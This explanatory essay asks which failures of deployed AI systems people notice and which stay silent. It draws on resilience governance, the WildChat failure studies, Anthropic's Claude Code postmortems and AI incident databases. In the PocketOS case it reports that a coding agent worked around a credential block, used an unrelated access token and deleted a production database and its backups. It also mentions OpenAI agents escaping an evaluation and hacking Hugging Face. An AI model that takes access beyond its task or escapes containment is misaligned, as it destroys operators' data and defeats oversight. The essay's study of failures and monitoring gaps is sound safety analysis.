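# Observable and silent harms from AI failures in deployment

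## What resilience assumes, and what makes a failure observable or silent

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write software, summarise medical visits, answer customers and operate other computer programs sometimes fail in ways that their developers' tests did not reveal. Some failures are noticed within minutes because a service stops or somebody takes offence, while others go unnoticed for months because the output looks normal and the people it affects have nothing to compare it with. Several writers on AI governance argue that nobody can find every danger in advance, so societies should get better at limiting harm and recovering from it. How well that works depends partly on which harms people would notice.

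A *failure* occurs when an AI system does something other than what its users or operators needed or were entitled to expect. *Harm* is a loss to a person, an organisation or the public that follows from a failure. Many failures cause no harm, as when a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours to someone who never visits the shop. A *latent failure* is a fault in a deployed system that testing did not reveal and that shows only under some conditions. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes one in a tool from the health-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation, then missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. Its training inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the model had learned partly from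 doctors' own recognition of the disease.

Harm is *observable* if someone would notice it and connect it to the AI system in the ordinary course of events. It is *silent* if nobody would notice it, or connect it to the AI system, without looking for it. Harm can therefore be silent even when the person harmed notices it. A patient with untreated sepsis knows they are very ill, but has no way of knowing that the AI system should have sounded an alert an hour earlier.

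A *trace* is any evidence a failure leaves, such as an odd output, a log entry, an injury or a shift in a statistic. A *reference* is the correct answer, or some other standard, that someone can compare an output against. *Attribution* means connecting a noticed harm to the AI failure that caused it. The *detection lag* is the time between when a failure first occurs and when someone able to act recognizes it. A *check* is a deliberate search for failures, such as an audit sample, a planted test case or an automated monitor.

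### The resilience strategy

*Resilience* is the capacity to limit, absorb and recover from harm, as distinct from preventing access to a technology. The legal scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, define it more briefly as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". They compare it with three other ways of governing a new technology. Risk analysis estimates dangers beforehand and reduces them to a tolerable level. Precaution holds a technology back until somebody has shown it to be safe. Liability makes the responsible party pay after an injury. Resilience also operates after the injury, but people plan for it beforehand, for example by installing a kill switch to use if the technology fails.

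Marchant and Stevens like resilience because regulators respond to harms that have happened, and the public does not lose a useful technology to fears that never come true. They make an exception for risks that are both serious and irreversible, such as research that makes a flu virus more contagious, where they think the case for precaution is much stronger. In 2017, they gave AI as their example of a technology that resilience suits best, because they saw the danger from superintelligent systems as "diffuse and distant". Nine years later, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) had to address how hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

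Narayanan and Kapoor adopted the 2017 definition in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, and they are now the best-known advocates of the strategy for AI. They argue mainly against nonproliferation, meaning policies that keep powerful AI in few hands, for example through licences or a ban on models that anyone can download. They think such policies are unenforceable because the technical knowledge is already widespread, and brittle because a single leak can defeat them. The measures they recommend however AI develops include early warning systems, adverse event reporting requirements and whistleblower protections. An adverse event rule obliges a company or hospital to tell a regulator when a product appears to have hurt someone. Whistleblower protections shield employees who reveal what their employer would rather keep quiet. All of these measures help information about harm reach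 people who can act on it.

Resilience involves more than waiting for complaints. According to the essay, it "combines elements of ex ante and ex post approaches", meaning measures taken before harm and measures taken after it. Many of these work even if nobody notices a particular harm. In a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, from May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan point to better software patching, automated testing, payments to people who report security holes, and the screening of orders for synthetic biology. A company that screens orders can refuse a dangerous one without anyone having detected an attack. Marchant and Stevens's list includes similar measures, such as redundant systems and stockpiles. It also includes product recalls, kill switches and emergency powers for regulators, but those do nothing until somebody knows that something is wrong.

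Advocates of resilience acknowledge that it depends on detecting harm. Marchant and Stevens call early detection "a key aspect" of resilience and concede that monitoring a product after release can be "difficult, expensive, and burdensome". The May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute recommends that government build early warning systems and calls government's record on resilience so far "underwhelming". By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, were still calling resilience the most neglected part of a broad portfolio of defences, and arguing that it must become the central one. The part of the strategy that responds to harm therefore assumes either that harm is visible without monitoring or that somebody pays to look for it.

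The first assumption holds most easily in one of Marchant and Stevens's own examples, in which software companies release early versions that they know contain bugs and let users report the glitches. This works well for glitches that users can see. Marchant and Stevens use a second example to criticize liability, but it is also a bigger problem for resilience than they acknowledge. Suppose someone breathes in carbon nanotubes and suffers lung damage. Many companies make or use nanotubes, so the victim does not know whose product caused it. No studies of exposed people exist. The damage may take decades to appear, and by then the manufacturer may have closed and the evidence of exposure may have deteriorated. A recall needs less proof than a lawsuit, and a regulator with good population statistics can act without identifying which product harmed any one victim, but someone still has to suspect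 nanotubes.

Defenders of resilience reply that if testing missed a fault, risk analysis missed it too, so silent harm gives no reason to prefer more analysis before release. Of the four approaches, only precaution avoids the problem, and it does so by giving up the technology for as long as the doubt lasts. The reply seems right, but it leaves open how many failures people would notice and so be able to respond to. Judging that requires following a failure from its origin to its repair.

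### From fault to repair

Eight things have to happen, in order, before a failure leads to a response. Epic's sepsis tool is the example here, with the later steps filled in for illustration.

1. A *fault* exists in the system. The model leans on antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis.
2. A *triggering condition* exposes it. A patient arrives whom no doctor yet suspects of having sepsis.
3. *Harm* follows. Treatment starts later than a working alert would have allowed.
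4. The harm leaves a *trace*: a sicker patient, a series of laboratory results, an alert log with nothing in it.
5. Someone *notices* that the case went badly.
6. Someone makes the *attribution*. Here that means laying the tool's alerts beside the eventual diagnoses, since one missed alert looks like one difficult case.
7. That person *reports* it to the hospital, the maker or a regulator.
8. Somebody with the power to do so makes the *repair*, by retraining the model, withdrawing it or putting a safeguard around it.

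If the path breaks before the third step, the failure stays latent and nobody has lost anything yet. If it breaks at any later step, the harm is silent in practice, however large it is. Notice failed in the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, which cut power to about 50 million people. Marchant and Stevens trace the blackout to one alarm processor that should have alerted operators to trouble. The nanotube victim notices the harm but cannot attribute it to its cause. Reporting fails when the person who knows fears their employer or a lawsuit, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor want protection for both whistleblowers and outside researchers. Even a complete report may not lead to action. Marchant and Stevens observe that once the US Department of Agriculture had approved a genetically modified crop for sale, it had no legal authority to act if the crop later caused problems. The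 harm would then continue even though people knew about it.

A harm must pass through every step before anyone can respond to it, so moderate losses at each step compound. If 80 per cent of harms leave a usable trace, and people notice 80 per cent of those, attribute 80 per cent of what they notice and report 80 per cent of what they attribute, then about 41 per cent of harms reach someone able to respond. These figures are invented, but the shares multiply whatever their values. If only 5 per cent of harms passed one step, at most 5 per cent could reach someone able to respond, however well the other steps worked.

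### Detected and undetected, loud and silent

Safety engineers faced the same problem long ago, in equipment that sits idle until there is an emergency. A shut-off valve that has rusted open looks just like a working one until someone needs it closed. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, defined terms for such cases in its standard IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997). In the volume of definitions, a failure is *dangerous* if it could put a safety system into a hazardous state or leave it unable to function, and *safe* if not. A failure of either kind is *detected* if diagnostic tests, periodic proof tests, an operator's inspection or normal operation reveal it. Otherwise it is *undetected*, or "covert". Engineers worry most about failures that are both dangerous and undetected.

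Engineers put a number on this. *Diagnostic coverage*, DC, is the fraction of dangerous failures that the automatic tests catch. The equipment maker Schneider Electric writes out the split in its glossary. If λ<sub>D</sub> is the rate of dangerous failures, then

λ<sub>DD</sub> = λ<sub>D</sub> × DC (detected) and λ<sub>DU</sub> = λ<sub>D</sub> × (1 − DC) (undetected).

If a controller has ten dangerous failures per million hours and its diagnostics detect 90 per cent of them, they miss one per million hours, which proof tests are meant to find.

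The standard counts a failure as detected if any test finds it, whereas an observable AI harm has to become apparent in ordinary use. A silent harm can therefore still be detectable with the right check. The standard's arithmetic is also harder to apply to AI. It needs λ<sub>D</sub>, the total rate of dangerous failures, which according to the IEC text engineers can predict reasonably well for random hardware faults but not for systematic ones, such as errors in specification or software. Almost everything that goes wrong in an AI model is systematic. No parts catalogue lists a model's diagnostic coverage, so someone has to estimate it, for example by planting known errors and counting how many the monitoring finds.

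In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) make a similar distinction for AI gateways, the programs that pass requests and responses between an application and several companies' language models. They call a failure *loud* if standard monitoring registers it, such as a crash, an error code or a refused request. They call it *silent* if the request returns HTTP 200, the web's code for success, and passes every health check, but the content is wrong.

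Their clearest case came from their own stress tests. A gateway kept the histories of several conversations in shared memory. With five conversations running at once, nearly all kept their continuity. With 100, their continuity score fell to about 28 per cent, because the backup model was receiving fragments of other people's conversations. Every request was still recorded as successful. Pandey and Singh found the bug only because they happened to be running a benchmark that tests whether a model keeps track of a conversation. In ordinary use, they suggest, it would have looked like a vague, intermittent drop in quality.

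The other failure classed as silent is odder because it produced an error message. A model requested two operations at once, a gateway numbered both requests zero, and the receiving program joined them into one unreadable string. The error message appeared one turn later and led the developers to look for a fault in the network. They could see the error but misattributed its cause, and classifying failures only as observable or silent hides that.

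Pandey and Singh conclude that the most severe failures are silent, but their evidence is thin, since only two of the five entries in their catalogue are silent. They also left severity out as a separate dimension because they think detectability almost determines it, which builds much of the conclusion into the scheme. One of the loud failures was also serious. When 100 agents all retried a failed request at the same moment, a quarter of requests failed permanently. Their point about survivorship is stronger. Engineers mostly find, report and fix the bugs that set off alarms, so a bug tracker under-represents the others, much as a collection of AI incidents drawn from the news under-represents those that don't become news. Pandey and Singh also looked for failures in the behaviour of the models themselves, but found no report specific and well explained enough to include. They attribute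 this empty row to the difficulty of documenting such failures, and it shouldn't be taken as evidence that they are rare.

The shared-memory bug also shows that whether a failure is silent depends on who is looking and what they measure. Anyone running the benchmark could easily see the collapse, even though it did not show up in error rates. Similarly, a patient who sees only their own appointment cannot tell that a scheduling program gives people from one district later appointments, but an auditor with a year of records can find the pattern in an afternoon. A description of a harm as silent is therefore incomplete unless it says who cannot see the harm and which records they have, since a check could change either.

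### Six questions to ask in advance

For a failure that has not happened yet, the path can be restated as six questions. It helps to ask them about each person who might notice the failure: the user, the operator, the person affected, and an outside auditor.

1. Does anyone see the output? A program that ranks job applications and discards the lowest tenth produces decisions that may never meet a human eye.
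2. Do they have a reference? Somebody who asks for a translation usually cannot read the original. A programmer who asks for code can run it, which tests whether it works and leaves open whether it is secure.
3. Is the harm distinctive, or does it resemble something common? A chatbot that insults a customer has done something people remember. Late diagnoses and rejected loan applications happened every day before AI.
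4. Can the victim connect the harm to the AI? Many people do not know that software had a part in a decision about them.
5. Does the discoverer have a reason and a channel to report? A user who spots a mistake and corrects it in ten seconds has solved the problem and will probably tell nobody.
6. Does the evidence last? Some harms take years to surface, and logs, recordings and old model versions may be gone by then.

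The first two questions are about noticing the harm, the next two about attributing it, and the fifth about reporting it. The last question applies to every step, because evidence has to outlast the detection lag. One bad answer does not make a harm silent if another observer can make up for it. A harm is silent when the answers are bad for everyone who would ordinarily encounter it.

### A deleted database and a missing symptom

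PocketOS is a small company that makes reservation software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Crane, gives a first-hand account of losing the company's data in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. The agent searched for another way in, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the firm that hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume held both the live database and its backups.

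The failure was then reported, recorded and fixed quickly. Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. On Saturday morning, people came to collect rental cars and the staff had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the rental firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. By Monday, the incident was in the AI incident register kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, as *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Railway recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported, and changed its system. Deletions through its website already waited 48 hours, but deletions through its programming interface had taken effect at once. Both now wait, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, a Railway employee.

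The people involved still disagreed about much of what happened. Crane believed that the newest usable backup was three months old. Abdelwahab replied that Railway keeps separate copies off site and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Crane complained that every Railway token gives access to everything. Abdelwahab answered that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Crane also quoted a "confession" in which the agent, when asked, listed the rules it had broken. The logged command is better evidence, because a language model's explanation after the event is more generated text and may not describe what led to the act, even if the model isn't concealing anything. These disputes did not slow the response, because nobody doubted that the data was missing or which program had removed it.

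In an invented case with a smaller error, a patient sees a doctor about a painful knee and mentions, on the way out, some tightness in the chest when climbing stairs. Software drafts a summary of the visit that describes the knee well but leaves out the chest tightness. The doctor reads the draft, finds nothing wrong and signs it. Four months later the patient has a heart attack, and a different doctor opens the file.

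| Question | Deleted database | Omitted symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone see the output? | Yes: the service stops for every customer | Yes: the doctor reads the summary, and perhaps the patient does |
| Do they have a reference? | Yes: everyone knows the bookings should be there | Only the doctor's memory of the visit, or a recording |
| Is the harm distinctive? | Yes: months of data vanish in seconds | No: heart attacks without recorded warning are common |
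| Can the victim connect it to the AI? | The founder can, from the agent's session; a customer at the counter cannot | Hardly: the patient would have to read the note and know that software wrote it |
| Is there a reason and a channel to report? | Yes: a business at stake and a public post | Weak: a doctor who spots the gap adds a line and moves on |
| Does the evidence last? | Yes: the command and the missing volume | The note lasts, but it shows no gap; the recording may not |

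The cases differ most in the second row. In both failures something is missing, and people notice that only if they know what should be there. Every rental firm knew that it had bookings. But the second doctor has no reason to think that the first visit concerned anything other than a knee, and every sentence in the summary is accurate.

The table also shows that whether a failure is observable or silent depends little on the technology. If the same agent had used the same token to change the daily rate on a few hundred bookings, PocketOS's service would have kept running with plausible numbers and perhaps a few puzzled customers. The failure in the medical case, in turn, can become observable. If the patient reads the note that evening and remembers the stairs, the draft can be corrected before any harm follows. If the clinic keeps its recordings, an auditor can compare a sample of visits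 with their summaries and find missing symptoms long before a patient has a heart attack.

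## Estimate how many failures users and operators notice

Estimating what share of failures people notice requires counting the ones they missed, which means searching records in which nothing looks wrong. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, did this for 100,000 ChatGPT conversations. They judged that 63 per cent contained a failure, and that in 79 per cent of those the user gave no sign that anything had gone wrong. These figures can be a starting point for estimating how often users would notice some other failure, but they need several corrections first.

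### Conversations in which nobody complained

The conversations come from WildChat, a collection whose organisers gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their chats without identifying details. It holds just over a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, mostly with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Potts and Sudhof took the English ones, dropped those in which the model immediately refused or that WildChat had tagged as explicit or adversarial, and randomly sampled 100,000 of the rest.

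Potts and Sudhof call a failure *visible* if the user reacted to it, for instance by correcting the chatbot, expressing frustration or repeating the request, and *invisible* if the user did not react. A conversation with both kinds is *mixed*. Of the 62,557 conversations with a failure, 7,632 (12 per cent) had only visible failures, 49,368 (79 per cent) had only invisible ones and 5,557 (9 per cent) were mixed. They conclude that a monitor relying on complaints and corrections would catch just 12 per cent of failures. That is a little too low, because the monitor would also flag the mixed conversations, for a total of 21 per cent of conversations with a failure. In about two fifths of the flagged conversations, it would catch only some of the failures.

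Checking even one transcript can take a person a lot of research, so AI models did the labelling, in two stages. First, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each went through a conversation turn by turn and marked which of 63 signals were present, such as a factual error or a correction by the user. Then Opus 4.6 read a summary of those marks, without the conversation itself, and decided whether there had been a failure and of what kind. To test the method, Potts and Sudhof had GPT-5.4 do the second stage as well for 10,000 conversations. The two models agreed 94 per cent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

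κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

These rates make the labels look more reliable than they are. The 94 per cent is an average over four yes-or-no questions (visible or not, invisible or not, and so on), and two models that choose different labels still agree on the two questions to which both answered no. The rates for the separate labels imply that the models chose different labels for about 12 per cent of conversations. Both models also worked from the same summary. When each read the conversations directly, kappa fell to 0.62, and in the first stage it was only 0.49 for whether the chatbot had made a factual error. All of these rates compare one model with another, not with a person who knew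 the right answer. Potts and Sudhof argue that the labelling models could detect failures reliably because they were much more capable than the chatbots in WildChat. That is plausible for a wrong date or a broken formula, but less so for whether a user got what they wanted.

Potts and Sudhof sorted the invisible failures into eight archetypes, and a single conversation could show several. Each of the three most common archetypes occurred more often than all the visible failures combined. The examples here are invented.

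- In a *walkaway*, the user leaves without getting what they needed and without saying so. Someone asks why a printer will not connect, gets five generic suggestions and never writes again.
- In a *silent mismatch*, the chatbot gives a plausible answer to a different request. Someone wants a funny toast for a colleague's retirement and gets a polished speech about the company.
- In a *confidence trap*, the chatbot states something false with complete certainty and the user accepts it. A student asks where a quotation comes from and gets a title, a page number and the wrong author.

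The other types are rarer. In a *drift*, a chat about cheap dinners turns into an essay on nutrition. In a *death spiral*, the chatbot repeats the same broken formula after every correction. In a *contradiction unravel*, it says a visa takes ten days, then says six weeks three answers later. In a *partial recovery*, it corrects a date but not the timetable based on that date. Potts and Sudhof kept a last category, the *mystery failure*, for anything else, and the labelling model used it for only ten conversations.

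People in a confidence trap don't know that anything is wrong, but people who walk away may have noticed that the answer was useless. The walkaway is the most common archetype and also one of the hardest to identify. When the two models read the conversations directly, they agreed only 49 per cent of the time on whether a conversation was a walkaway.

### Users who notice and say nothing

Potts and Sudhof therefore measured whether users objected, a later step between fault and repair than noticing. Other research suggests a wide gap between noticing and objecting. *Feedback by Design* (2026) asked 16 people to recall chatbot conversations that had gone badly. Ten mentioned the chatbot losing track of the context, so they had noticed the failure. Inexperienced users tended to simply abandon the conversation. Some did not know they could give feedback, and others said ChatGPT had never asked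 for any.

Feedback buttons pick up only a few more failures. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports on a research chatbot that the public used in the second half of 2022. Users gave a thumbs-down to 2.2 per cent of its messages, and only 31 per cent of users ever pressed a feedback button. Most of the thumbs-downs were for replies that made no sense or were off topic. A reader can recognise both faults without knowing the right answer, but would need to know the correct date to spot a false one in a fluent reply.

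In 63 per cent of WildChat conversations, the user also sent only one message and the chatbot replied once, so the user never sent a message that could have contained a complaint. The invisible share of failures is 79 per cent across all conversations but 50 per cent in the longer ones. If short and long conversations failed equally often, about 96 per cent of the failures in one-message conversations were counted as invisible, which follows almost automatically from the definition. Even 50 per cent probably overstates the share of failures that users overlook, because no user message follows the last answer in a longer conversation either. Potts and Sudhof reply that one-message conversations matter because there are so many of them. That is true, but the user's silence in those conversations still doesn't show whether they noticed a failure.

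An invisible failure does not necessarily cause harm. The labels cover any output that was wrong, off target or inadequate, so a weak birthday poem counts the same as a wrong dose of medicine. Nobody followed users after the chat ended to find out who had acted on a bad answer. Potts and Sudhof's 79 per cent is a share of failures, but the share of harms that pass without complaint could be lower if people check more carefully when the stakes are high, or higher if the damaging errors are mostly confidence traps.

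How often users object depends a good deal on what they are doing. Among the ten most common subjects, software development had the strongest association with visible failures. Potts and Sudhof attribute this to code being easy to verify and to the people who write it, who tend to know enough to spot mistakes and push back. Their measure of association can exaggerate small differences, and the contrast is weaker in the raw counts, but the pattern is consistent with records of people using coding agents. *SWE-chat* (2026) found that the most common type of user in a session was the "expert nitpicker", who kept to a stable goal and meticulously corrected the agent's work. Even in "vibe coding" sessions, where people leave most of the programming to the agent, this type made up the largest share, at 36.7 per cent.

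Users' skill also makes a large difference to how many failures are visible. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, labelled about 21,000 WildChat conversations from the period up to July 2025. Among the most skilled users, 59 per cent of failures were visible, against 12 per cent among the least skilled. The most skilled users also met failures in more of their conversations (64 per cent against 24 per cent) and attempted much harder tasks. Part of the gap in visibility comes from the method. The labelling model counted refining an answer as a sign of skill and passively accepting it as a sign of low skill, so users who complained were more likely to rank as skilled. Even so, the range shows that an estimate from one group may not hold for another. A company that hears about most failures when its own engineers test a tool should expect to hear about a much smaller share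 when it sells the tool to the public.

WildChat's chatbots are now old, so Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the one-message requests to four newer models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-4.1) and two from Anthropic (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6). The failure rate fell from 41.7 per cent for the original answers to under 10 per cent. The great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible, which was almost inevitable with only one message per conversation. The fall in the failure rate is better evidence, because the requests and the labelling method were the same for old and new answers.

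Its exact size is less certain. The baseline of 41.7 per cent is hard to reconcile with the main sample, where at least 57 per cent of one-message conversations must have failed for the published totals to add up. Opus 4.6 was also grading its own answers and those of comparable models, and a model is likely to miss errors it would make itself.

In the labelling models' comparison of the original answers with Sonnet 4.6's, cases of wandering off topic fell from 74 to none and stalled conversations fell by 95 per cent, but unstated assumptions about what the user wanted fell by only 37 per cent, from 316 cases to 199. Anyone can see that a chatbot has changed the subject, but readers notice an unstated assumption only if they think to ask what the chatbot assumed. If this pattern holds generally, newer models fail less often, but users object to a smaller share of the remaining failures.

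### What operators' tests and monitors miss

Operators can learn of failures from tests, logs and automatic monitors as well as from users' complaints. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines how Microsoft learned of incidents in its cloud services between June 2020 and February 2024. Customers and engineers reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents in generative AI services, and monitors detected the rest. In other cloud services, customers and engineers reported only 13.7 per cent.

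Immaturity explains some of the difference, since nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. The monitors were also often adapted from ones built for other kinds of service. They measured things like failure rates and response times, which can stay normal while a model returns nonsense. Chen and colleagues note that users often found the incidents in which the model ran without errors but produced bad output. People's reports were also more reliable, with 6.6 per cent false alarms against 11.0 per cent for the monitors. The data include only incidents that somebody detected, so counting any that nobody reported would raise the share that monitors missed.

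*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines a single system, a personal assistant that Wu owns and operates. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing an evening digest, and delivers the results through messaging apps. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the assistant was failing while every automatic indicator looked normal. The system's 4,286 tests and 827 further audit checks kept passing during most of the incidents. A person discovered about 70 per cent of the failures by reading the output as a user would and noticing something odd, such as a digest that looked shallow, a message split into too many pieces, or an analysis that had not arrived the day before.

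In one incident, a malformed character made a request fail, and the error messages ended up among the program's research notes. A language model assigned to find themes in those notes then wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the assistant delivered as a routine insight. In another incident, the assistant wrote "task complete" notes into a file that the surrounding software happened to treat as a control file, and every reply reached the user blank for the next 13 hours.

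The longest silent failure lasted 60 days. The operating system was denying a backup job access to an external disk. It was also denying access to the diagnostic tools, and their empty results were recorded as normal. Several weeks of that time were spent ruling out wrong explanations, so finding the cause was a large part of the problem.

Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the audit checks that existed beforehand could have caught them. Those checks could not have fully caught any of the incidents, and would have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had ever thought to check for the cause. The checks that Wu added afterwards were much better at stopping repeats, blocking 13 of the 15 at least in part. Because such checks only cover failures that someone has already imagined, it helps to have a person read a digest, since they can object to something they had never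 imagined.

The 70 per cent comes from one system with one human operator, who Wu concedes may be unusually attentive, so it is not a rate to apply elsewhere. The tests' score of nearly zero is partly true by definition, because a fault they caught would never have become a silent incident. The list also omits failures that were still silent in June. An AI assistant helped write both the incident reports and the paper. Still, the study shows that thousands of tests can pass while the product is plainly wrong to anyone who reads it. Wu now sets aside half an hour a week to read the output, and has a language model review each day's output as well.

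### Complaints that found what tests had missed

Most companies' products have far more users than Wu's assistant, and a few will speak up even if most do not. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, complained for weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic confirmed the decline in a postmortem on 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, and traced it to three changes.

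| Change | In effect | Days | Effect on users | Why testing did not prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | The model reasoned less before answering | Tests showed slightly lower quality, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
| Memory bug | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | After an hour's pause, the model lost its earlier reasoning at every turn instead of once | The code passed human and automated reviews, tests and staff use |
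| Length limit | 16 to 20 April | 4 | An instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls made the code worse | Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline |

The change to the effort setting was hardly a latent failure, because Anthropic announced it inside the product and let users reverse it, though most kept the default. Tests had detected the loss of quality, and the company learned from complaints how much people minded.

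The memory bug is the clearest example of a fault that every test missed. Two unrelated experiments made it harder for Anthropic to reproduce, and one of them hid the bug in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. The company has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

Anthropic identified the length limit as a problem only after complaints led it to run a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the model's instructions. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop, and the company withdrew the instruction at once.

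Users noticed quickly, and most of the delay came afterwards. Anthropic began investigating in early March, within days of the first change, but had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation in feedback. The changes affected different groups of users on different dates, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. At first, neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems.

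Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), published on 16 April, shows how little outsiders could tell about the cause. Some users suspected that Anthropic had deliberately weakened the model to save computing power. Another theory was that nothing had changed and people had just got used to a tool that once seemed magical. By that day Anthropic had reversed the effort setting and fixed the memory bug, and it introduced the length limit the same day.

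According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic denies that it was not open about the problems and that it ever degrades its models on purpose. One engineer quoted by Nolan said that people's denials could make you question the quality of your own work, so users can mistake the model's failures for their own. A commenter quoted by InfoQ (2026) suggested that the company should at least tell users when it changes the model's standing instructions.

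According to Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), one bug degraded some answers from Claude Sonnet 4 between 5 August and 4 September 2025, and a separate bug affected two models from 26 August to 5 September. The company later described three bugs in all. A routing error affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Internal checks missed the problems at first, and Anthropic identified them only after numerous reports from users, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. The reports did not point to any single cause because each bug produced different symptoms at a different rate.

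Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, picked out two explanations from that postmortem. The evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still pass a test that scores only the final result. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited when engineers could look at users' conversations, especially those users hadn't sent in as feedback. A complaint therefore both alerted engineers to a problem and gave them a conversation to examine. Loosening the rules would speed up diagnosis but reduce privacy for users whose conversations were fine. Making feedback easier to send would bring some of the same benefit without that loss of privacy.

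Complaints can also be false alarms. In 2024 there was a similar wave of complaints about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder reported that Anthropic said it had found no widespread problem and had changed neither the model nor the system that runs it. Anthropic was probably right, since people notice more of a tool's flaws as they get used to it. But a company's failure to find a fault is weak evidence that there is none, as both later episodes showed.

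An estimate for a new system therefore needs two numbers. The first is the share of individual failures that users object to. For a general chatbot, WildChat suggests somewhere between a tenth and a half, depending mainly on how long the conversations are and who the users are. The second is the chance that at least one affected person will complain, which can be close to certain even if the first number is tiny. If one affected user in a hundred complains, a fault that reaches 10,000 people still produces about 100 complaints, although whether anyone can pick them out depends on how many other complaints there are. An operator with a hundred users would get one complaint and could easily dismiss it.

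However, the second number does not always grow with the number of users, because a million people who all lack a reference will produce no more reports than one. Claude Code's users had two advantages. Many were expert programmers, though Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, warned in remarks quoted by Nolan that novices would not catch the flaws. They could also compare the tool with its version from a month earlier. Every fault in both postmortems was a change for the worse, so users could use their memory of better answers as a reference. Users cannot make that comparison when a fault has been there since launch. If a tool for summarising medical visits has always left out one symptom in fifty, the doctors who use it have never seen it do better.

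## Estimate how many noticed failures reach the press, incident databases and regulators

Users who complain about an AI failure usually tell only the company. Journalists, researchers and regulators can respond only if the failure reaches a record they read. Nobody has measured what share of noticed AI failures gets that far. Researchers have made similar measurements for the side effects of medicines, which doctors have been able to report on official forms for decades, and typically found that about 6 per cent were reported.

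### How a failure becomes a recorded incident

A non-profit organisation runs the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms and near misses from deployed AI. Anyone can submit a case, and volunteer editors review the submissions and group all reports of the same event under one number. In January 2025 the database held 869 incidents drawn from 4,406 media reports, according to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues). By mid-November 2026 the numbering had reached 1,828.

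Some of the reports come from the organisations involved, after they had decided to make the failure public. Recent entries include a New York hospital's notice that a radiology research project had used patients' data without authorisation, and a Japanese city's announcement that its self-driving bus had hit a stone wall.

The database's growth is hard to interpret because its editors add older incidents as well as new ones. They added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, according to Atherton, one of the editors, and 148 between May and July. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes seeing reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election, then searching back through the local press for earlier cases that foreign media had missed. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns against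 treating such clusters as measures of how often incidents occur, but they also hint that similar searches of other countries' local news might find many more cases.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to scan news articles. It classes an event as an incident if harm has occurred and as a hazard if harm plausibly could occur. In early December 2026 it listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, up from about 17,048 in mid-September. It therefore added around 230 a week, compared with about 14 a week for the AI Incident Database since the end of July. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the two count. Of the nine entries the monitor showed for 2 December, six were hazards, including Elon Musk's warning that AI could wipe out humanity and a British minister's advice to keep two bank accounts. The monitor's larger total is no better as a guide to silent harm,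 because it only includes what somebody has already published.

Narayanan and Kapoor, whose resilience strategy needs this kind of information, call the AI Incident Database valuable in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay but warn that its cases have passed through "the selective and biased process by which such incidents become news". They also point out that people can usually trace the harm in a transport crash to a faulty product, whereas researchers still dispute what harm social media does. A record built from news will therefore be better at capturing AI failures whose harm is easy to trace to a product.

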